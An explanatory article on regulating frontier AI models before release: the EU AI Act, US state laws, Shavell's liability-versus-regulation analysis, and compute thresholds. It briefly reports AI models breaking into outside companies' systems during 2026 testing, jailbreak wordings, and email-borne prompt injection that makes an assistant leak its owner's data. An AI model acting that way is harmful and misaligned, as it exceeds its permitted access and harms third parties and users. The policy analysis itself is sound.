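# Regulating frontier AI models before release, and how far one market's rules reach abroad

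## What does it mean to regulate an AI model in advance, and why would one market's rules matter elsewhere?

Regulating an AI model in advance means putting duties on its developer before the model has harmed anyone, such as testing it and reporting the results before release. Lawyers call this ex-ante regulation. Ex-post regulation applies after the event, through liability for damage or penalties for harmful use. European competition law has moved some way from ex-post towards ex-ante regulation. Authorities used to investigate after a suspected breach, but the EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits some practices of the largest platforms outright (Siegmann and Anderljung, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). One law can also combine the two approaches. California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of very large models to submit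 safety plans. It would also have let the state's attorney general seek damages if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025).

Most of the advance rules of recent years concern frontier models, which Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* defines as those that represent the current state of the art. A model leaves the frontier when better ones overtake it, and each law has to define which models count as frontier. Few companies can afford to build such models. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the number of American firms that can afford one at five to ten. Most of the other companies are Chinese. Governments elsewhere seldom have a leading developer within their borders, but their residents use the models. They can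 set terms for selling to those residents, as the European Union did with its AI Act of 2024.

### The life of a frontier model

Legislators can attach a duty to any stage a model passes through. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, developers first collect and clean training data. In pre-training, they run the data through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a base model with broad but unrefined knowledge. Duties can begin this early, since a company must notify the European Commission when it is developing a model with systemic risk, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

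In post-training, developers make the base model useful by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding the answers they want. They alternate between training and testing until the model behaves as specified. The tests therefore run on many versions, and a rule that requires testing before release has to specify which version counts and how late the developer may still change it. Developers then combine the model with other software into a system that people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. The company that builds the system may not be the one that trained the model.

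Developers usually use a model in-house before releasing it to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. This phase can last for weeks or months. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, and may let the model read the company's code, run programs on its servers or start new training runs. Outsiders see almost none of this. A model can do harm even if no customer is using it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission that their systems had carried out attacks during testing, according to news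 agency reports in Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three companies.

Kwon and Casper contrast this with medicines and nuclear power. American drug companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before trials begin, and nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. AI rules instead borrowed an assumption from ordinary product law, that a company finishes a product and then sells it, and that the risk starts with the sale.

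Legislators have begun to cover this gap, but unevenly. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all call for private periodic reports on models in internal use, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The Code is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It is unclear whether the Act itself covers internal use. It applies to "providers", which develop a model or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name. Its definition of covered models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a model should still count as placed on the market if a company has built it into its own working systems.

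Release triggers most of the Act's duties. The legal term is "placing on the market", which means making the model available in the EU for the first time, whether through an app, an interface for other companies' software or a downloadable file. Companies continue developing the model afterwards by fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools and data. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, anything the original developer does to a model after the large pre-training run is part of that model's life, whether before or after release. An update therefore does not create a new model, and the duties continue after launch. Developers must reassess a systemic-risk model when its capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper point out that developers themselves decide what counts as material, which weakens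 the requirement.

### Rules on uses and rules on models

Suppose an employer buys software that sorts CVs. A rule on that use would require whoever sells or runs the software to check it for bias, for example against older applicants. The obligation depends on the task, so it applies whatever the model's size. The AI Act contains rules of this type. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting among the "high-risk" uses, along with scoring exams and loan applicants.

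A rule on a model, by contrast, requires the developer to assess what the model could do in anybody's hands, such as help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, before knowing who the customers will be. The Act also has rules of this type. They cover "general-purpose AI models", which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products.

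Both sets of rules apply in advance. A company must put a high-risk product through a conformity assessment before selling it, much as a maker of medical devices does. Whether a rule applies before or after release is a separate choice from what it regulates, although debates about AI often conflate the two. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that the Commission could enforce the duties on model providers from 2 August 2026, while amendments to the Act pushed the rules for most high-risk uses back to December 2027. Until then, the developer of the model inside the CV-sorter may face duties that the seller of the CV-sorter does not.

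Supporters of rules on uses want developers to be free to experiment without licences and technical standards. Supporters of rules on models would rather put the burden on a few rich developers and leave everyone else free to use the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses raise costs for every business that wants to adopt AI, and so end up burdening developers as well. They also argue that rules on models focus on one component, when a modern system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power it uses while running. They would instead regulate any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research or computing.

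### Four kinds of advance rule

Advance rules also differ in how much they leave to the developer's judgement. Disclosure rules leave the most, because they only require the developer to tell the authorities or the public certain things. Providers of general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content and, with some exceptions for open-source models, keep technical documentation, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out. The value of disclosure depends on whether anyone can check it. Kwon and Casper note that under SB 53, California receives summaries of the risks but not the test data behind them, and that the law provides no independent means of verification.

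Mandatory risk management requires the developer to act on what it finds. For models with systemic risk, the EU requires developers to evaluate the model, take steps to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The developer still assesses the model itself and initially decides whether the result is good enough.

In an outside audit, someone other than the developer examines the model or the company's procedures. The auditor needs access, perhaps even to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which many developers guard as their most valuable secret. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in outside audits. Companies would first share the results of their own tests, and independent bodies such as government AI safety institutes would later run tests themselves.

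A licence, or prior approval, is the strictest option because the developer may not release the model until a regulator agrees. In the same proposal, approval is the last step, and a regulator who found the test results unconvincing could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before allowing deployment.

Under the AI Act, a developer notifies the Commission and may then launch a model without waiting for a licence. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). But if it is slow to act, the model stays on sale, whereas a licensing regulator's delay would keep it off the market. Some rules fall between the four kinds, such as New York's requirement that the developers its law covers register with the state. Officials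 can see from the register which companies to watch but, as Kwon and Casper observe, not which models those companies run in-house.

### Market access and the Brussels effect

EU legislators can set the terms on which a San Francisco AI laboratory sells to people in Europe, as they already do for foreign chemicals and food, though they cannot close the laboratory. Anu Bradford writes in *Exporting Standards* (2014) that a foreign company must either adjust to the EU's standards or forgo the EU market, and that it can rarely afford to forgo it. That last claim is less certain for AI. A developer can avoid the EU's terms by keeping a model out of Europe, in which case Europeans go without it.

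The fines also matter because providers want access to the market. A model provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, however small the European share of its sales.

A rule sometimes spreads beyond the market that made it. Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this effect in her 2012 article *The Brussels Effect* and published a book of the same name in 2020. The book traces the influence of EU rules in fields from data privacy to environmental protection, according to Columbia Law School's *Anu Bradford Analyzes ‘The Brussels Effect’ in Her Groundbreaking New Book*. Bradford distinguishes two forms of the effect.

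A de facto Brussels effect occurs when companies follow EU rules outside the EU even though no law there requires it. A company that has built a compliant product for Europe may find it cheaper to sell that product everywhere than to maintain a second version. Whether it does depends on conditions such as the size of the European market and the cost of keeping the versions separate.

A de jure Brussels effect occurs when other governments adopt rules modelled on the EU's. Bradford argues that exporters often help bring this about, because once they have paid to meet the European standard, they have a reason to lobby for it at home, where it would also bind their domestic rivals.

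A company may behave the same way in Europe and elsewhere for reasons that neither term covers. If a developer publishes a safety plan because California requires it, or was already publishing one before any law existed, that isn't evidence of a Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung applied both ideas to AI in 2022 and tentatively expected both effects for parts of the EU's rules. But they were judging a draft that mainly covered uses of AI and had no specific duties for general-purpose models, so their forecast applies only indirectly to frontier models.

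### Where the developers are, and who makes the rules

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state is their home as well as a market for their models. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's signed the RAISE Act that December. Illinois is the other American state whose rules matter here. The states have acted without comprehensive federal legislation in place, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), and much of the federal government's effort so far has gone into limiting state laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, would originally have barred states from adding new duties in risk transparency, outside audits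 and incident reporting. In November 2026 one of the sponsors released an outline that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. Members of both parties support compulsory risk rules for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

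China is home to DeepSeek and other AI developers and has its own AI rules. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that companies would follow those rules in products sold elsewhere, because firms often already make separate products for the Chinese market. In the EU, DeepSeek and OpenAI are both foreign providers, and both are supervised by the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose models.

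These governments' laws raise two questions. The first is whether it makes sense to impose duties before a model is released, instead of punishing whoever misuses it afterward. The second is whether rules made for one market change what developers do and what governments require elsewhere.

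## Why regulate the model before release instead of punishing harmful uses afterwards?

Courts deal with much everyday harm after it happens. A builder whose wall falls on a parked car has to pay for the damage, which encourages other builders to take more care. The case for regulating frontier models before release is that they might do more damage than anyone could pay for, and that by then nobody could withdraw the model.

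Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made this case in detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They worried about models that could, for example, evade human control or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The models in use at the time did not appear to have such abilities, but the authors thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could have them. Some of the white paper's 24 contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and others at universities and think tanks. They did not necessarily endorse all of it.

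Nobody can fully predict what a new model will be able to do. A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are, as the white paper acknowledges. Models also gain abilities after release. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and a model can do more with a search engine than without one. A regulator who watched only hospitals, power stations and other sensitive sectors could miss the first people to find a dangerous use.

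This unpredictability also limits what testing before release can achieve. The white paper quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some abilities are discovered only after a million people have used a model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers' duties to continue after release. Developers would repeat a lighter assessment about every three months and remain able to withdraw a model at short notice.

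Safeguards are unreliable too. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get round the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends them the data of the assistant's owner. Developers can also hardly build safeguards against abilities they do not know a model has.

Finally, models can spread beyond their developers' control. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on request, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Other developers can also reproduce a model independently, as a group of researchers did with DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 after about two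 years. The white paper warns that such cases are not necessarily typical, and some of them did good. But a court can do little about a criminal abroad who has a copy of the weights, and a developer that publishes them cannot take them back. Thieves may even get the weights before release, so Anderljung and colleagues considered licences for developing a model as well as for deploying it.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

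Steven Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics, asked when the prospect of paying for an accident is enough to make people careful. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984) compares liability with safety regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

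Liability has the advantage over regulation when the people creating a risk understand it best. Shavell gives the example of a man cutting down a tree in his backyard, who can judge better than any authority whether it will hit the neighbour's garage. For frontier models, the knowledge is split between the developer, which knows its model, and government specialists, who may know more about pathogens or hostile hackers. Neither side knows enough when a model turns out to have an ability that nobody expected.

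By contrast, the risk that a developer could not pay for the harm it causes is a reason to regulate before release. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses "judgment proof" for someone who cannot pay in full what a court has found them liable for. Large firms can be judgment proof as well as poor individuals. A nuclear accident, for instance, could cost more than the operator is worth.

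The threat of liability also weakens if victims are unlikely to sue. Someone with lung cancer may never know whether conditions at work caused it. Similarly, victims of a cyberattack may not find out which model the attacker used. Even if they do, the developer could argue that the attacker alone was to blame.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while regulators have to supervise everyone all the time. That advantage is smaller for frontier models because so few developers need supervision.

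Shavell put the problem into a formula in a companion paper. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, imagined a firm that spends an amount *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as the firm spends more. If an accident would do harm *h*, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises *x + p(x)h*. The firm, however, minimises

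*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

where *q* is the chance that someone sues and *y* is the firm's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a firm cannot pay out more than it has. The two sums match only if a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full. Otherwise the firm takes too little care.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer worth $10bn is about to release a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $500bn of harm. A $50m precaution would halve that chance. Suppose also that the victims would certainly sue and win.

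| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 0.1% | 0.05% | |
| Expected harm to society | $500m | $250m | $250m |
| Expected liability of the developer | $10m | $5m | $5m |

Society would gain $200m on balance from the precaution, but the developer would lose $45m, because it can never pay more than its $10bn, however large the damage. If the developer looks only at its expected costs, it will not take the precaution.

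A larger possible harm would not give the developer more reason to take the precaution. If the harm were $5tn, the precaution would save society $2.5bn in expectation, but the developer would still save only $5m. The developer's incentive depends on its own assets: it would break even if it had $100bn, or $200bn if there were only an even chance of a lawsuit. Liability therefore gives very rich developers more reason to be careful than it gives a start-up with an equally dangerous model. This calculation leaves out reputation and the consciences of staff, either of which might persuade a company to spend the money anyway.

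### What the regulator has to know

A government could order the developer to take the precaution, but the regulator would then have to know which precaution works. If it picks a useless one, the developer spends $50m without making anyone safer.

With the numbers above, the order is worth making if the precaution has more than a 20% chance of working as hoped, since a fifth of $250m is $50m. The case for the order is much more sensitive to a mistake about the danger itself. If the true chance of an accident is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, halving it saves only $25m in expectation, so the order costs more than it saves even though the precaution works. The order breaks even at a chance of one in 5,000, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that finely. Anderljung and colleagues expected estimates of the scale and probability of such harms to be "exceedingly difficult and contentious".

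Shavell's regulator also cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it must set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safe firms and too lax for the dangerous ones. In his numerical example, an accident would cost between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on who caused it. Liability alone did better than regulation alone when each party had $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, but regulation did better when each had $60,000 and a 50% chance.

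Combining regulation with liability was often best. In the $80,000 case, the ideal legal minimum was $70 of care per party with both, compared with about $86 under regulation alone, because the threat of a lawsuit led most parties to exceed the minimum. For AI, this suggests requiring a modest set of precautions while keeping developers liable for harm they cause even when they comply.

It also explains why proposals for advance rules emphasize information. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to register and report to the government so that regulators could learn what they were regulating. They reserved licences for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggested possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. They also warned that a regulator with too little expertise of its own would come to depend on the companies it supervised.

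### Is safety a property of the model?

Rules on models depend on an examiner being able to learn something useful about danger from the model itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in Normal Tech. They point out that a phishing email may just tell someone that a deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious content is in the attachment, which isn't part of the model's input, so the model could be sure of refusing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

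Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about general biology, and the hard parts, such as obtaining materials and culturing cells, take place in a laboratory. They would put most defences against misuse at the point where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of malicious links, for example, already stop phishing emails, whether a person or a model wrote them.

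Supporters of rules on models accept much of this. Anderljung and colleagues had already written that whether a model's behavior is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that is invisible during development. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to the essay that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, so ruling out either doesn't help. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions. They think it is important to train models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

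Narayanan and Kapoor would keep testing as an early warning for defenders, for instance that AI can now automate a cyberattack from scanning social media profiles to covering its tracks. They want outsiders to lead it. A developer that finds its model useful to hackers, and can't prevent this, must admit to knowingly releasing it, so they conclude that developers are better off not finding out. That is a reason for a law to require outside testing, even if most of the defences it prompts are outside the model.

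The essay's argument is mainly about people misusing models and, by its own account, applies less strongly to accidents. In the incidents of 2026, models broke into outside systems while their own developers were testing them, and no malicious customer was involved. The essay therefore gives a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof that a model is safe, but a much weaker reason not to require the test.

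### Regulating too early or too late

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Critics of early AI rules emphasise how little is known. In 2023 even supporters of advance rules described the available tests as immature. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that testers mostly used improvised methods to see whether they could provoke a particular bad behaviour, and that the results relied heavily on the tester's judgement. They feared that premature rules would lock in these methods, and that licensing the models of the day might burden developers more than the risk justified. A law that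 required the tests available in 2023 might well have missed what went wrong in 2026.

One answer is to write the duty into law and leave the method open. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes an approach that starts with broad principles and adds more specific rules as knowledge improves. For example, a law might require developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities, while a standards body kept revising how they should do it. But a broad duty leaves the developer to decide what is enough to comply.

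Waiting to regulate also carries risks, and they are greater for AI models than for many other products. Unlike a faulty car, a model can't be recalled once thousands of people have copied the file. It therefore makes sense to impose some duties early, as long as legislators can easily amend the details.

### Who can afford to comply

A company needs much the same team to test a model whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so the cost of testing weighs most on small firms and can protect large ones from competition. Licensing might protect them even more directly, by concentrating power in the companies that hold a licence. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged both dangers, and also that companies whose expertise the government needs may steer the rules in their own favour. Readers may well see that last danger in the white paper itself, which had contributors from three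 leading AI companies.

Their reply was to keep the rules narrow, so that smaller companies can build on the most capable models and leave the hardest safety problems to those models' developers. The government could also subsidise compliance for smaller organisations. The argument is more convincing for AI than it would be for an industry like restaurants, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model even without regulation.

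The case for regulating before release depends on dangerous models staying expensive to build. If millions of people could build them, Anderljung and colleagues expected governments would have to turn to regulating uses and protecting society against attacks. Legislators who want to spare small developers are betting that this will not happen soon, or that they will notice in time when it does.

### Could liability or insurance do the job?

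Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that AI should be governed mainly through tort law, under which victims sue for damage. He disagrees with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who had described tort law as a "gap-filler" until governments introduced proper regulation. Weil thinks liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers put others at risk without bearing the cost.

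Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims, and he does not claim that existing American law is adequate. He proposes making developers pay sooner, through punitive damages. If a model caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay damages for the larger risk as well. This would work only if small accidents came before large ones, and if someone sued over the small ones.

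Insurance would make the developer pay for the risk before any accident. In the invented example, a fair premium for the full $500bn of harm would be $500m without the precaution and $250m with it, so the developer would spend $50m on the precaution to save $250m on the premium. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains why the developer would not buy that policy unless the law required it. A company gains nothing by insuring against damages it would never have to pay. The paper cites strong evidence that environmental liability gives firms too little reason to take care when they could not pay the damages, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

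AI would be harder to insure than an oil well because frontier models have not caused frequent disasters, so insurers have few past losses to base a price on. The insurer would also need to be able to pay $500bn, or it would be judgment-proof too.

Weil's more recent version combines strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless, with punitive damages and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. He was to defend it in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026). Compulsory insurance is also an advance rule, because someone has to measure those capabilities to set the level of insurance, and the developer has to buy the policy before an accident. The remaining dispute is whether a regulator or an insurer should judge how careful a developer has been, and Shavell's results give no reason to rely on only one of them.

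### How lawmakers moved from uses to models

European legislators first set out to regulate uses of AI, and the Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it was soon obvious that one model could serve thousands of purposes. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of such models. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn and argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct. In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on a chapter for general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers whose models pose systemic risk.

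Other governments' approaches varied. Britain planned in a 2023 policy paper to regulate AI according to the context of its use, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would later recommend. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests to the federal government, but did not make them wait for approval. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He could end the reporting requirement on his own because Congress had never put it into a statute.

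California's legislature tried to go further with SB 1047, which combined compulsory safety plans with damages after a catastrophe, a joint use of regulation and liability in Shavell's terms. OpenAI and other companies opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. His reasoning was close to the argument that safety depends on context. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that relies mainly on disclosure and incident reports.

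By 2026 some developers were asking for binding rules. On 9 September, OpenAI called on Congress to pass national ones before it adjourned in December. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). OpenAI asked for common testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity requirements and compulsory incident reports. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, it also asked for evaluation "gates" before deployment. These could come close to a licence, depending on who controlled them. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that a senior executive had also endorsed compulsory third-party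 reviews.

This was a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation, as NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* noted. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against, and said that a recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind. Newsom signed two of them, both modest, the same day. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that SB 813 sets up a way to approve independent evaluators but does not itself require developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, but audits under that law do not have to come from registered auditors until 2029.

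Critics close to the White House told reporters that the companies wanted rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller rivals. OpenAI answered that the rules should cover only the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and should not restrict open models, which anyone can download and adapt. That would spare small competitors, but leaving open models unrestricted fits badly with the argument that models spread, because nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released.

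Anthropic had supported tighter regulation for longer than OpenAI, but Amodei's proposal of 12 September asked governments for less than OpenAI's had. He wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks, badges and the freedom to publish. He asked Washington for an exemption from competition law so that rival companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) observed in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei described had been binding in the EU since August 2025, and that his post did not mention Europe.

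## Which models and companies are covered?

Lawmakers have to define frontier models before knowing what the models can do. The EU and the three American states with such laws all start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶, ten times higher, and then use a company's revenue to decide whether it has heavier duties.

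### Why legislators count computation

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model for dangerous abilities. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Act's recitals conclude that because training takes a lot of planning, providers should know in advance whether a model will exceed the compute threshold.

Compute is also a rough guide to a model's ability. Developers have found that models improve in regular ways as computing power increases. Caputo (2025) notes that regulators can use these patterns, known as scaling laws, to predict approximately how large an advance a new model will be.

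Officials who review the definitions in California's SB 53 must consider how simple they are to apply and whether outsiders can verify who is covered, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Compute is hard for outsiders to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism for checking that a developer has reported its compute accurately or disclosed every training run.

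The usual estimate for a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters (its adjustable numbers) on every piece of text, is

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

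6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model is therefore at nearly four times the EU's threshold but well below California's. A computing cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second, the size at which President Biden's 2023 order required cloud companies to report, would need about four and a half days at full capacity to do this much computation. Real training runs take longer because chips never work at full capacity throughout.

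Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. If a tenth of the 405 billion parameters were active for each token, the total would be 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds.

### The European tests

The AI Act does not say how much compute makes a model "general-purpose", but the Commission suggested a figure in guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. A model generally qualifies if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video, as SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) reports. The figure is only indicative, and a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, however much compute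 its developer used.

The Act presumes that a model trained using more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). The provider can try to rebut this presumption, but it must prove that its model is an exception.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria it must consider include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and how many businesses use the model, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* sets out. This lets the Commission cover a small but unusually capable model, though only once officials have noticed it.

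Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ test or learning that they will meet it. They can calculate compute from their plans, so the deadline may fall before training begins.

A company that adapts someone else's model can also become a provider. Under the guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. If the company doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

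The one-third rule exempts thousands of businesses that adapt models for their own customers. But it measures how much compute a change takes, and a change that takes little can still be dangerous. For example, someone can remove the safeguards from an open model with very little compute, far below the limit.

### What a free licence exempts

The EU exempts developers who give their models away from some documentation duties. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The developer then doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply it to companies that build on the model, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training content.

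The Commission interprets "free" strictly. A model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence allows only research or requires companies with very many users to ask for separate permission, or if its developer charges for access. Many models that their developers call open are therefore not exempt.

Models with systemic risk do not get the open-source exemption either. Meta published the weights of its 405-billion-parameter model, but even a fully free licence would not have exempted a model of that size. The 10²⁵ threshold therefore matters more to open developers than to closed ones, because open developers who cross it lose the exemption as well as taking on the extra duties.

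The American state laws make no such distinction in their definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, as a developer does when it publishes the weights. But the act exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research.

### Compute and revenue in three states

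The three states use almost the same definitions. The table's Illinois entries follow the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of the bill that passed its first chamber. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same revenue figure for the signed law.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
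|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Compute that counts | Original training and later modifications, including reinforcement learning | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500m in the previous year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Official review of the law | Yearly, first due by 1 January 2027 | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 | Yearly, first due by 1 January 2029 |

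A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500m has lighter duties. New York's law places no duties on a company that only uses other developers' models or builds applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York's original law defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100m on compute in total, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

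The change makes compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a very capable model and still avoid the heavier duties, though a test based on spending would cover it. It might also be judgment proof, in Shavell's term.

Including affiliates does at least stop a rich company from putting its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales.

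### How many models cross the lines

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁵ FLOP that was available in the EU as of July 2024, and outside estimates put a few other models in this group, including GPT-4. By April 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ FLOP and two were above 10²⁶.

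*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which cites those estimates, projects 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). The paper warns that these totals do not translate directly into the number of models the AI Act covers because, for example, some developers may not offer their models in Europe.

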